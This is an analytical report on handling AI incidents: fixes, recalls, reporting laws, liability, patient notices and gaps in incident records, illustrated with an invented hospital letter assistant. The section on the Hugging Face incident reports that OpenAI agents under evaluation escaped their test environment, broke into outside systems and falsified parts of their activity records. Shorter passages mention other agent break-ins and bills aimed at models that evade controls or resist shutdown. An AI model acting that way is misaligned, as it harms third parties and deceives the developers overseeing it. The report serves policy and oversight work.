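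| Versions | Assistant 2.6 replaces 2.5; same model, same instructions |
| Tests | 60 allergy cases and one with an empty reply, no errors; link to the test record |
| People | Who wrote the change, who tested it and who approved it |
| Where and when | This hospital on 19 May; other customers from 20 to 22 May |
| How to undo it | Return to 2.5 and switch off the allergy line |
| When to remove it | Only after another tested safeguard handles missing allergies |

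The last field might have helped Anthropic's engineers, who had a reason for removing their workaround but didn't know everything it did. The invented provider records the new wording of its instructions as a separate change. If it made both changes at once and a new error appeared, nobody would know which one to undo.

Someone other than the author of the correction should decide whether the system returns to service. That person needs the test results, the list of new errors and a plan for switching the function off again. Starting with one ward is sensible, but a week without errors there is weak evidence that the correction works. If the ward sends 70 letters that week and about 10 concern patients with an allergy, finding no errors in those 10 is still consistent with an error rate of up to roughly 30%, by the rule of three. The trial can expose an obvious failure, but the case for returning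 to service rests mainly on the earlier tests.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices offer some of the best public evidence on how often AI products need correcting after sale. In the United States, a recall can be a correction at the customer's site as well as a removal from the market. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. These 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, because the paper counts each pairing of a recall number and a device as one recall.

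Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route. That route, known as 510(k), does not require tests on patients before sale. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

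Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7), and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls. The researchers relied on published summaries, so a device without a reported study may still have had one. They also left out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls, so the true number of corrections is higher.

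Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. Among 903 devices, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After the researchers allowed for other differences, the estimated increase in risk was only 39% for devices with missing information about studies, and the interval around that estimate included no increase. Problems with how people used the device were the most common kind, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. In those cases the model may be working as designed, so the provider may need to change the screen, the user training or the permitted use.

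### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The review protects patients from careless updates but can delay improvements. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain planned changes in advance, so that they don't each need a new review. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

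Under the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, the manufacturer submits such a plan together with the device, and each planned change needs its own test with a pass mark set in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. Releasing a retrained model that fails its pass mark would be a deviation from the plan, and the FDA may seize the product or go to court. The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a small number of specific changes, and it asks manufacturers to tell users what has changed, for example through a version history.

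If the invented assistant were sold in the United States and counted as a medical device, its plan could include yearly retraining on new letters from adult surgical wards, with the 98% requirement as a pass mark. Extending the assistant to children would probably need a new review, because the FDA generally expects planned changes to stay within the approved uses. The plan would also be unlikely to cover an urgent correction for an unforeseen fault, so the provider would have to decide whether the correction is significant enough to need its own submission.

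Fibresolve's version 2 is an update made under such a plan, which had set the 10-point margin. The plans are voluntary, and a manufacturer can still submit any change for ordinary review. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the model after authorisation, so it doesn't learn while in use. *AEGIS* also notes that a gradual decline in performance is not a reportable event in the FDA's system, so a plan for updates is of little use unless the manufacturer also measures performance to see when an update is needed.

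### Errors that stay uncorrected and closing the record

Leaving an error alone is sometimes safer. Suppose the invented assistant repeats a sentence in 3% of letters, or about 1,200 a year. The provider tries a correction that removes the repetition but also deletes a necessary sentence in 0.2% of letters, or 80 a year. The provider keeps the old version because a missing sentence could hurt a patient, while a repeated one only annoys the family doctor.

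An error may stay uncorrected if its worst likely effect is minor, or if a tested safeguard catches it reliably and every available correction would do more harm. High cost alone is a poor reason to leave an error that could seriously injure patients, because the hospital can still stop using the function. The hospital should take part in the decision, since its patients bear the risk.

The provider enters an accepted error in the list of known risks, with its measured rate, its possible effects and the corrections tried. The entry also states why the error was accepted, who accepted it, what users have been told and when the decision will be reconsidered. It should name a condition that would prompt an earlier review, such as the error rate doubling or a new model becoming available. Without these details, people reading the list later can't tell whether the error was accepted or forgotten.

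Staff can close the incident record when they have corrected the affected letters, installed the correction everywhere, added the regression test and updated the list of known risks. If the cause is still uncertain, they can close the record with "cause not established" and a list of the explanations that investigators tested and ruled out.

It is easy to close an incident before the correction has been installed everywhere. Anthropic marked the incident resolved on 17 September on its public status page for the three faults, *Model output quality* (2025), but according to the postmortem linked there, it was still installing the routing correction on Amazon Bedrock. Few Bedrock requests had gone to the wrong servers, so the remaining risk was small, but a customer who read only the status page would have assumed the work was finished. Recording a separate closing date for each platform or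 hospital avoids this problem.

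## Reporting incidents to authorities and affected people

A closed incident record helps only the hospital and the provider that keep it, unless somebody reports the incident to the authorities, the affected patients and other hospitals that use the same assistant. Several laws require such reports, but each covers only certain organisations and kinds of harm.

### Who has to report, and how fast

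The table lists the main duties in the EU and the United States. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) is the source for the state-law deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
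| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice for general-purpose AI | Provider of one of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
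| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model, meaning one that took an exceptional amount of computing to train | A "critical safety incident" | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315, both from the start of 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Essentially the same as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |
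| US medical device reports | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
| | Hospital | Death or serious injury | Manufacturer and, for deaths, also the FDA | 10 working days |
| US crash reports, under the 2025 version of the federal order | Manufacturers and operators named in the order | A crash with automated driving or advanced driver assistance in use, if for example someone dies or goes to hospital | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 days; monthly for less serious crashes of self-driving vehicles |
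| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisation responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Under the code, a company that has reported an incident should send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

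The deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act run from the day the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. Suppose a patient of the invented hospital dies after taking penicillin. The hospital suspects the letter on 21 May but doesn't tell the provider until 27 May. If the hospital's date counts, the provider's ten days end on 31 May, leaving it four days to report. A contract requiring the hospital to report deaths to the provider within a day would avoid this delay.

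A provider that doesn't yet know the cause can send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. In the invented case, the provider should save a copy of version 2.5 and notify the authority before it installs version 2.6. The hospital can switch off the allergy line in the meantime, since this doesn't destroy evidence.

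The near miss, in which the pharmacist refused to dispense the penicillin, would not require a report under Article 73, because nobody was harmed. The US device rules might require one if the assistant counted as a medical device, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that would probably kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

### Article 73 and the delayed high-risk rules

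Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply six days later. The regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

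Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the regulation postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections. The most natural reading is that no provider has to report under Article 73 until December 2027, although a court could disagree.

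The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a final version.

The Digital Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes them to the national authority. Exceptions include medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

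These rules would apply only narrowly to the invented assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for healthcare and sorting emergency patients, but not writing letters. The assistant would be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale, and only from August 2028. Even then, Article 73 would require the provider to report only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. The provider would report a patient's injury under the EU's medical device rules, which have similar deadlines.

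### The US federal position

Hoefer writes that in October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers to immediately disclose any incident involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Within days, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how companies should report such incidents, including breaches and hacks, to the federal government.

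The demand has little visible legal force. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out of a test environment. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in the same month as the demand are voluntary. A company that ignored the demand would risk losing the White House's goodwill, and perhaps government contracts, but probably would not be fined. A carmaker, by contrast, must report a serious crash involving driver assistance within five days.

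The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, is one of several bills Congress is considering. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, developers of certain models would have seven days from discovering an incident to report it to the Department of Commerce. If there were a high risk of serious harm, the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving the report. The bill would cover harm that has already occurred as well as attempts by a model to evade controls, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down. Fines could reach $2 million.

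A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July with sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The last two letters of its acronym stand for "Evaluation" and "Reporting". Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

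### The Hugging Face incident under these rules

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment without being instructed to and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

The incident shows how narrow the state laws are. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the laws of California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was injured at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. It has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

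- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
- The incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote their analysis in July, it was unclear whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI. A later investigation found that some agents had falsified small parts of their activity records, which strengthens the case that deception occurred. The incident arguably also meets the second condition, because the evaluation was meant to test hacking skills on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far from mass injury. California officials concluded that the incident fell below the state's threshold,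 according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI.

Arnold and Llerena object that these conditions require a company to know the answers before it files a report meant to help find them. It may take weeks to establish whether a model deceived its developer. The invented hospital would have the same problem if staff had to prove what caused a wrong letter before opening an incident record.

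In the EU, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but it is disputed whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights duties or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

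The law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and OpenAI's handling of other incidents reflects this uncertainty. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission said in September it had received an incident report about a case in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website. But a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems.

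Another dispute is whether the Act's research exemption applies. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A laboratory test that accidentally reaches other companies fits neither description well. At least one of OpenAI's models in the incident was unreleased, which favours the exemption. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

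Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. In October, the office requested more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations. News reports described this as an investigation. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission officially says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

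### What METR was allowed to examine

No law required an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to conduct one. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

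| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI; METR concentrated on the last week |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mainly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged; about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning; answers from OpenAI staff |
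| Outside the scope | Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information; METR could describe the general scope and terms, and say whether important information was missing |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

OpenAI had planned for METR's investigators to visit for only two days. After METR pointed out gaps in the data in its first two drafts, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a more complete set of records. Outside investigators should ask for a second visit in advance, because some gaps become visible only once the analysis has begun.

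Three people could not read all the records in six days because each one was extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The data was also missing a small part of the relevant activity.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. This influenced its judgment during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

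METR now wants broader access for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, see complete records and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data for earlier examples. This search would help show whether warning signs had appeared during training, a question METR's investigation left out.

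### Whether near misses should be reportable

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. Since several jurisdictions already require incident reports, GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in the rules. It recommends extending them to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of cases that are serious enough, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and follow-up checks that developers have made promised repairs.

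The argument for reporting near misses to authorities is similar to the one for recording them internally. One hospital may see a dangerous allergy error once a year and consider it a fluke, while an authority that receives reports from 500 hospitals can see a pattern. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main choices in designing a reporting system.

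The main objection to mandatory reporting is the workload, which depends mostly on which incidents the law covers. Suppose 500 hospitals each report eight serious near misses a year, and each report takes two hours to write and 15 minutes to read. The hospitals would spend 8,000 hours, or 16 hours each, and the authority would spend 1,000 hours, which is manageable. If hospitals had to report every AI draft their doctors correct, however, there would be millions of reports, and the authority would probably overlook the important ones.

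Reporting during an incident can also add to the burden, because the engineers who could write the report are busy containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report after the company has resolved the incident. Companies could include less urgent events in periodic reports, and combine and anonymise some of them. Arnold and Llerena also want clear confidentiality rules, since a detailed report may contain trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could use.

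Arnold and Llerena would also require more detail in each report. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, which wouldn't tell an authority how the developer noticed the incident, how quickly it warned those affected, whether there had been earlier signs, or when it plans to restart the test. They add that as long as most reporting is voluntary, a company that answers such questions attracts more scrutiny than one that stays silent.

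Broad reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a law requires a report only when a company's own risk assessment finds a problem, the easiest way to avoid reporting is to do a superficial assessment. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessment.

### Liability, privilege and safe harbours

Companies also hesitate to report because a candid account can become evidence against them, as Hoefer points out. The legal risk from an agent's break-in is currently fairly small in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta argue that nobody clearly meets this condition when an AI system acts by itself. The risk could grow, since a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for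 people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Companies sometimes respond to legal risk by having lawyers direct the investigation. Legal privilege generally lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts. If the invented provider's engineers tell its lawyer that they knew about the missing allergy warning in March, a court may not be able to demand the lawyer's memo, but it can still ask the engineers what they knew in March and demand the event log. A company that shares a privileged analysis with its customers may also lose the protection. If the provider withholds its analysis for that reason, the other hospitals won't learn from it how to prevent the error.

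An organisation should keep the factual record of an incident separate from legal advice. Staff write down what happened in one document, and lawyers put their assessment of who might be liable in another.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects organisations from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also favours protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, but with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

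If reporting an injury ended the victim's claim, a company could use a report to escape the consequences of its own carelessness, and it would have less reason to prevent the injury. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

The effect of a safe harbour for incident reports depends on what it protects. Suppose a provider knew for three months that its assistant could wrongly say that a patient had no allergies, did nothing, and reported the fault promptly after a patient was injured. A rule that protected the provider from any claim connected with a reported incident would leave the patient without compensation. A narrower rule could bar the patient's lawyer from using the report in court but still let the lawyer prove the same facts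 with e-mails, logs and witnesses. The provider would then lose little by reporting honestly, and the patient would keep the claim.

American aviation has long had a limited safe harbour for pilots who report their own mistakes. If they report to a programme run by NASA within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI version could likewise exclude concealment and known faults that a company left uncorrected. It would still encourage reports of near misses, which companies have the least reason to disclose.

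The EU offers less protection to companies that report incidents. The Commission states that reporting a serious incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That statement may reassure managers, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the reported facts in a lawsuit.

### Open models and small deployers

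The state laws and Article 55 apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models. This makes supervision manageable, since there are few such companies and they know their models well. But these rules do not cover most organisations that use AI.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's RAISE Act, argues that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an agent built on it. The paper proposes also considering how independently the agent acts, where it is used and which tools it has. In a hospital, a weaker model that can send letters and cancel scans may do more harm than a stronger one that only answers questions.

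Open models are particularly difficult for incident reporting because anyone can download and run them on their own computers. If the invented provider ran such a model on the hospital's server, the model's developer would never see the false allergy letters, so it could not report them. The provider and the hospital would see them, but the RAISE Act doesn't apply to either. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisation that uses it.

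However, a small clinic cannot staff a reporting department and may not know which model its software contains. Matias and Zhang propose shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards for incident reports, and rules on conflicts of interest. In practice, a clinic could send one short form to its software provider and the authority at the same time, and the provider could add the technical details.

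CSET recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It also recommends setting up an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Reports from the public would help where neither the provider nor the deployer notices the harm or wants to report it. For example, a patient's daughter who finds a false allergy entry could report it. These reports will include misunderstandings and duplicates, so somebody has to check them.

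### What to tell affected people

A report to an authority rarely protects a patient in time. The AI laws described above mainly require organisations to inform authorities, so an organisation usually has to decide for itself whom else to tell. Data protection law is an exception. If the invented assistant put one patient's diagnosis into another patient's letter, the hospital would have to inform the first patient without undue delay if the disclosure posed a high risk to them.

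In the invented allergy case, the hospital told the 32 patients' family doctors on 17 May. It should have told the patients the same day, because a dentist or an emergency doctor might rely on the false letter alone. Anyone whose signed letter contains a dangerous error needs to know, even if the error hasn't caused harm yet. Patients don't need a warning about a draft that the doctor corrected before signing.

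The notice should begin with whatever the patient has to do. The hospital could write:

> Please tell any doctor, dentist or pharmacist who treats you that you are allergic to penicillin. The letter we sent to your family doctor on 15 May wrongly said that you have no known allergies. We have asked your doctor to correct your records. An AI system drafted the letter, and a hospital doctor checked and signed it. We do not yet know why the error happened. We will write again by 30 May. If you have taken an antibiotic since leaving hospital, please call us today on this number.

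Because this notice gives a date for the next message, the hospital can send it before it has found the cause. The notice also mentions the AI system, so the patient can ask whether the assistant wrote any earlier letters. The hospital should also tell an injured patient how to complain, obtain the records and seek compensation. Hospitals sometimes avoid apologising for fear of admitting liability, but many places, including England and most US states, have laws that limit the use of an apology as evidence.

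Organisations that an AI agent has broken into need more technical information, such as when the break-in happened, which accounts the agent used and what data it reached. They can then search their own logs, close the security gap and warn their customers. The notice must also reach someone who can act on it. Fischer and Presta write that after an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before telling the government and then sent an e-mail to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

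## How complete the records are, and how to check them

A failure reaches the public record only if somebody notices and reports it, and many people never report what they notice. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of several thousand health professionals. About 45% had encountered an adverse event with any kind of medical device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely, so these averages are rough.

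### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, according to its page *MDR Data Files*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers file over 95% of them, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices and counted the fields that were blank or marked "No information".

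| Missing information | AI devices | Devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, since the counts in the paper add up to 65%. Either way, the reports on AI devices were less complete. If a report gives no place or date, an investigator can hardly match it to a hospital's event log.

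MAUDE's categories can also mislead. It listed two deaths among the 943 reports, both of people using a blood glucose monitor, but according to the reports, neither death was related to the device. The only two reports on a remote patient monitoring platform were classed as malfunctions, but in both cases the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could lead to a patient's death.

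Some failures don't show up in a report on a single patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have the disease. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Somebody would have to compare all 100 predictions with the diagnoses to see the error.

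The number of reports on AI devices depends on how researchers search for them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found 489 reports for 691 devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* used a longer list of devices and counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025. Only 115 of those mentioned software, algorithms or programming, so many of the others may be unrelated to AI.

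### Published test evidence for the same devices

Lin and colleagues also read the FDA's public summaries of the evidence for the 691 devices, which the agency had cleared by July 2023. About 47% of the summaries omitted the study design, 53% omitted the number of patients or samples, and 95.5% did not describe the people in the study. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of ill patients that a device detects. Six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three had data on what happened to patients.

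A hospital that relies on such a summary can't tell whether the manufacturer skipped a test or ran it without reporting it. Reporting has improved in some areas and worsened in others. Among devices cleared from 2021 onwards, 19% had an assessment of bias between groups of patients, up from 2.5% before, but the share with published results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

Buyers elsewhere usually see less. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases. Most did not mark which devices use AI, and very few, such as those of the United States and Japan, included the clinical studies manufacturers had submitted. Approvals, adverse events and recalls are typically in separate databases with different search terms. Turri suggests linking public registers of AI systems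 to incident reports, which would let a hospital look up a product's history in one place.

### Crash reports on automated vehicles

The federal crash-reporting order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has produced one of the largest public files on failures of AI systems, but several reports in it can describe the same crash. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) had to merge duplicates and drop incomplete entries before analysing 1,477 crashes of self-driving vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. NHTSA also says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes classified driver assistance as self-driving, or the reverse.

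The written accounts are also incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares each account with the fixed fields of the same report to see how often the account leaves out a recorded fact. The resulting rate is only a minimum, since the comparison can't detect facts missing from both.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold text as confidential. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of self-driving vehicles to redact every crash description completely, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. Tesla released all 17 descriptions in May 2026. Electrek concluded that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two happened while a person was driving the car remotely. In one, the driver steered over a kerb and into a metal fence. Counting every redacted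 report as a failure of the automated driving would have misclassified that crash.

Tesla's reports on its driver assistance systems are still mostly blacked out. In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Electrek's journalists describe how they are matching the reports one by one with news of fatal accidents.

### What companies tell investors and the public

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed over 30,000 annual filings from companies listed on US stock exchanges. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but the mentions were often generic.

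Listed companies rarely mention particular AI incidents in their reports to the US securities regulator. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the 12 months after each incident.

| What the company's filings contained | Incidents | Share |
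|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the technology and the type of harm for only 84 of the 278 incidents. A filing might cover chatbots, for example, but not the kind of harm the company's chatbot had caused.

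Companies did report large financial losses. The property company Zillow disclosed about $304 million in charges for winding down its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors disclosed $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary.

An investor who read only the filings would have learned of almost none of the incidents, but the 1.3% does not mean that companies concealed the rest. Companies generally have to tell investors only what would matter to an investment decision, and the researchers rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity. The researchers also did not search press releases, company blogs or earnings calls. The sample contains only incidents that had already become public, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of them.

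Two academic surveys cover what AI developers publish about their products. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average fell to about 40, from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers had changed some criteria. Companies disclosed particularly little about how people use their models and what effects this has. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Both surveys record whether information is public, so a company could score well by thoroughly documenting poor tests.

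### Why a count of incidents is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and incident databases contain neither. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using its reports to calculate rates or compare devices, because people under-report events and nobody knows how often each device is used. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that the original 2021 version of NHTSA's order for vehicles likewise did not require companies to report the miles driven under automation.

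This invented comparison of two letter-writing assistants shows how much the missing numbers matter:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 3 |
| Letters written | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million letters | 6 | 30 |
| Share of failures that staff report | 5% | 60% |
| Actual failures | 240 | 5 |
| Actual failures per million letters | 120 | 50 |

Product A has four times as many failure reports as product B, but B has five times as many reports per letter. A is still the worse product if B's hospitals report more than five times as large a share of their failures as A's do. This would be true if A's hospitals reported only one failure in 20 and B's reported most of theirs. Such a difference could easily arise if B's maker puts a report button on the screen and A's maker doesn't.

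Chance adds further uncertainty. With only three reports, the 95% interval for B's reporting rate runs from about 6 to 88 per million.

Public databases built largely from press reports also depend on what journalists choose to cover, so they are more likely to include a strange answer from a famous chatbot than a wrong dose in a hospital letter. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 incidents, found too little reporting by the systems' developers and users. The number of incidents recorded also depends on how they are collected. In 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,140 incidents in total, while the OECD's largely automated monitor was adding about 330 a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

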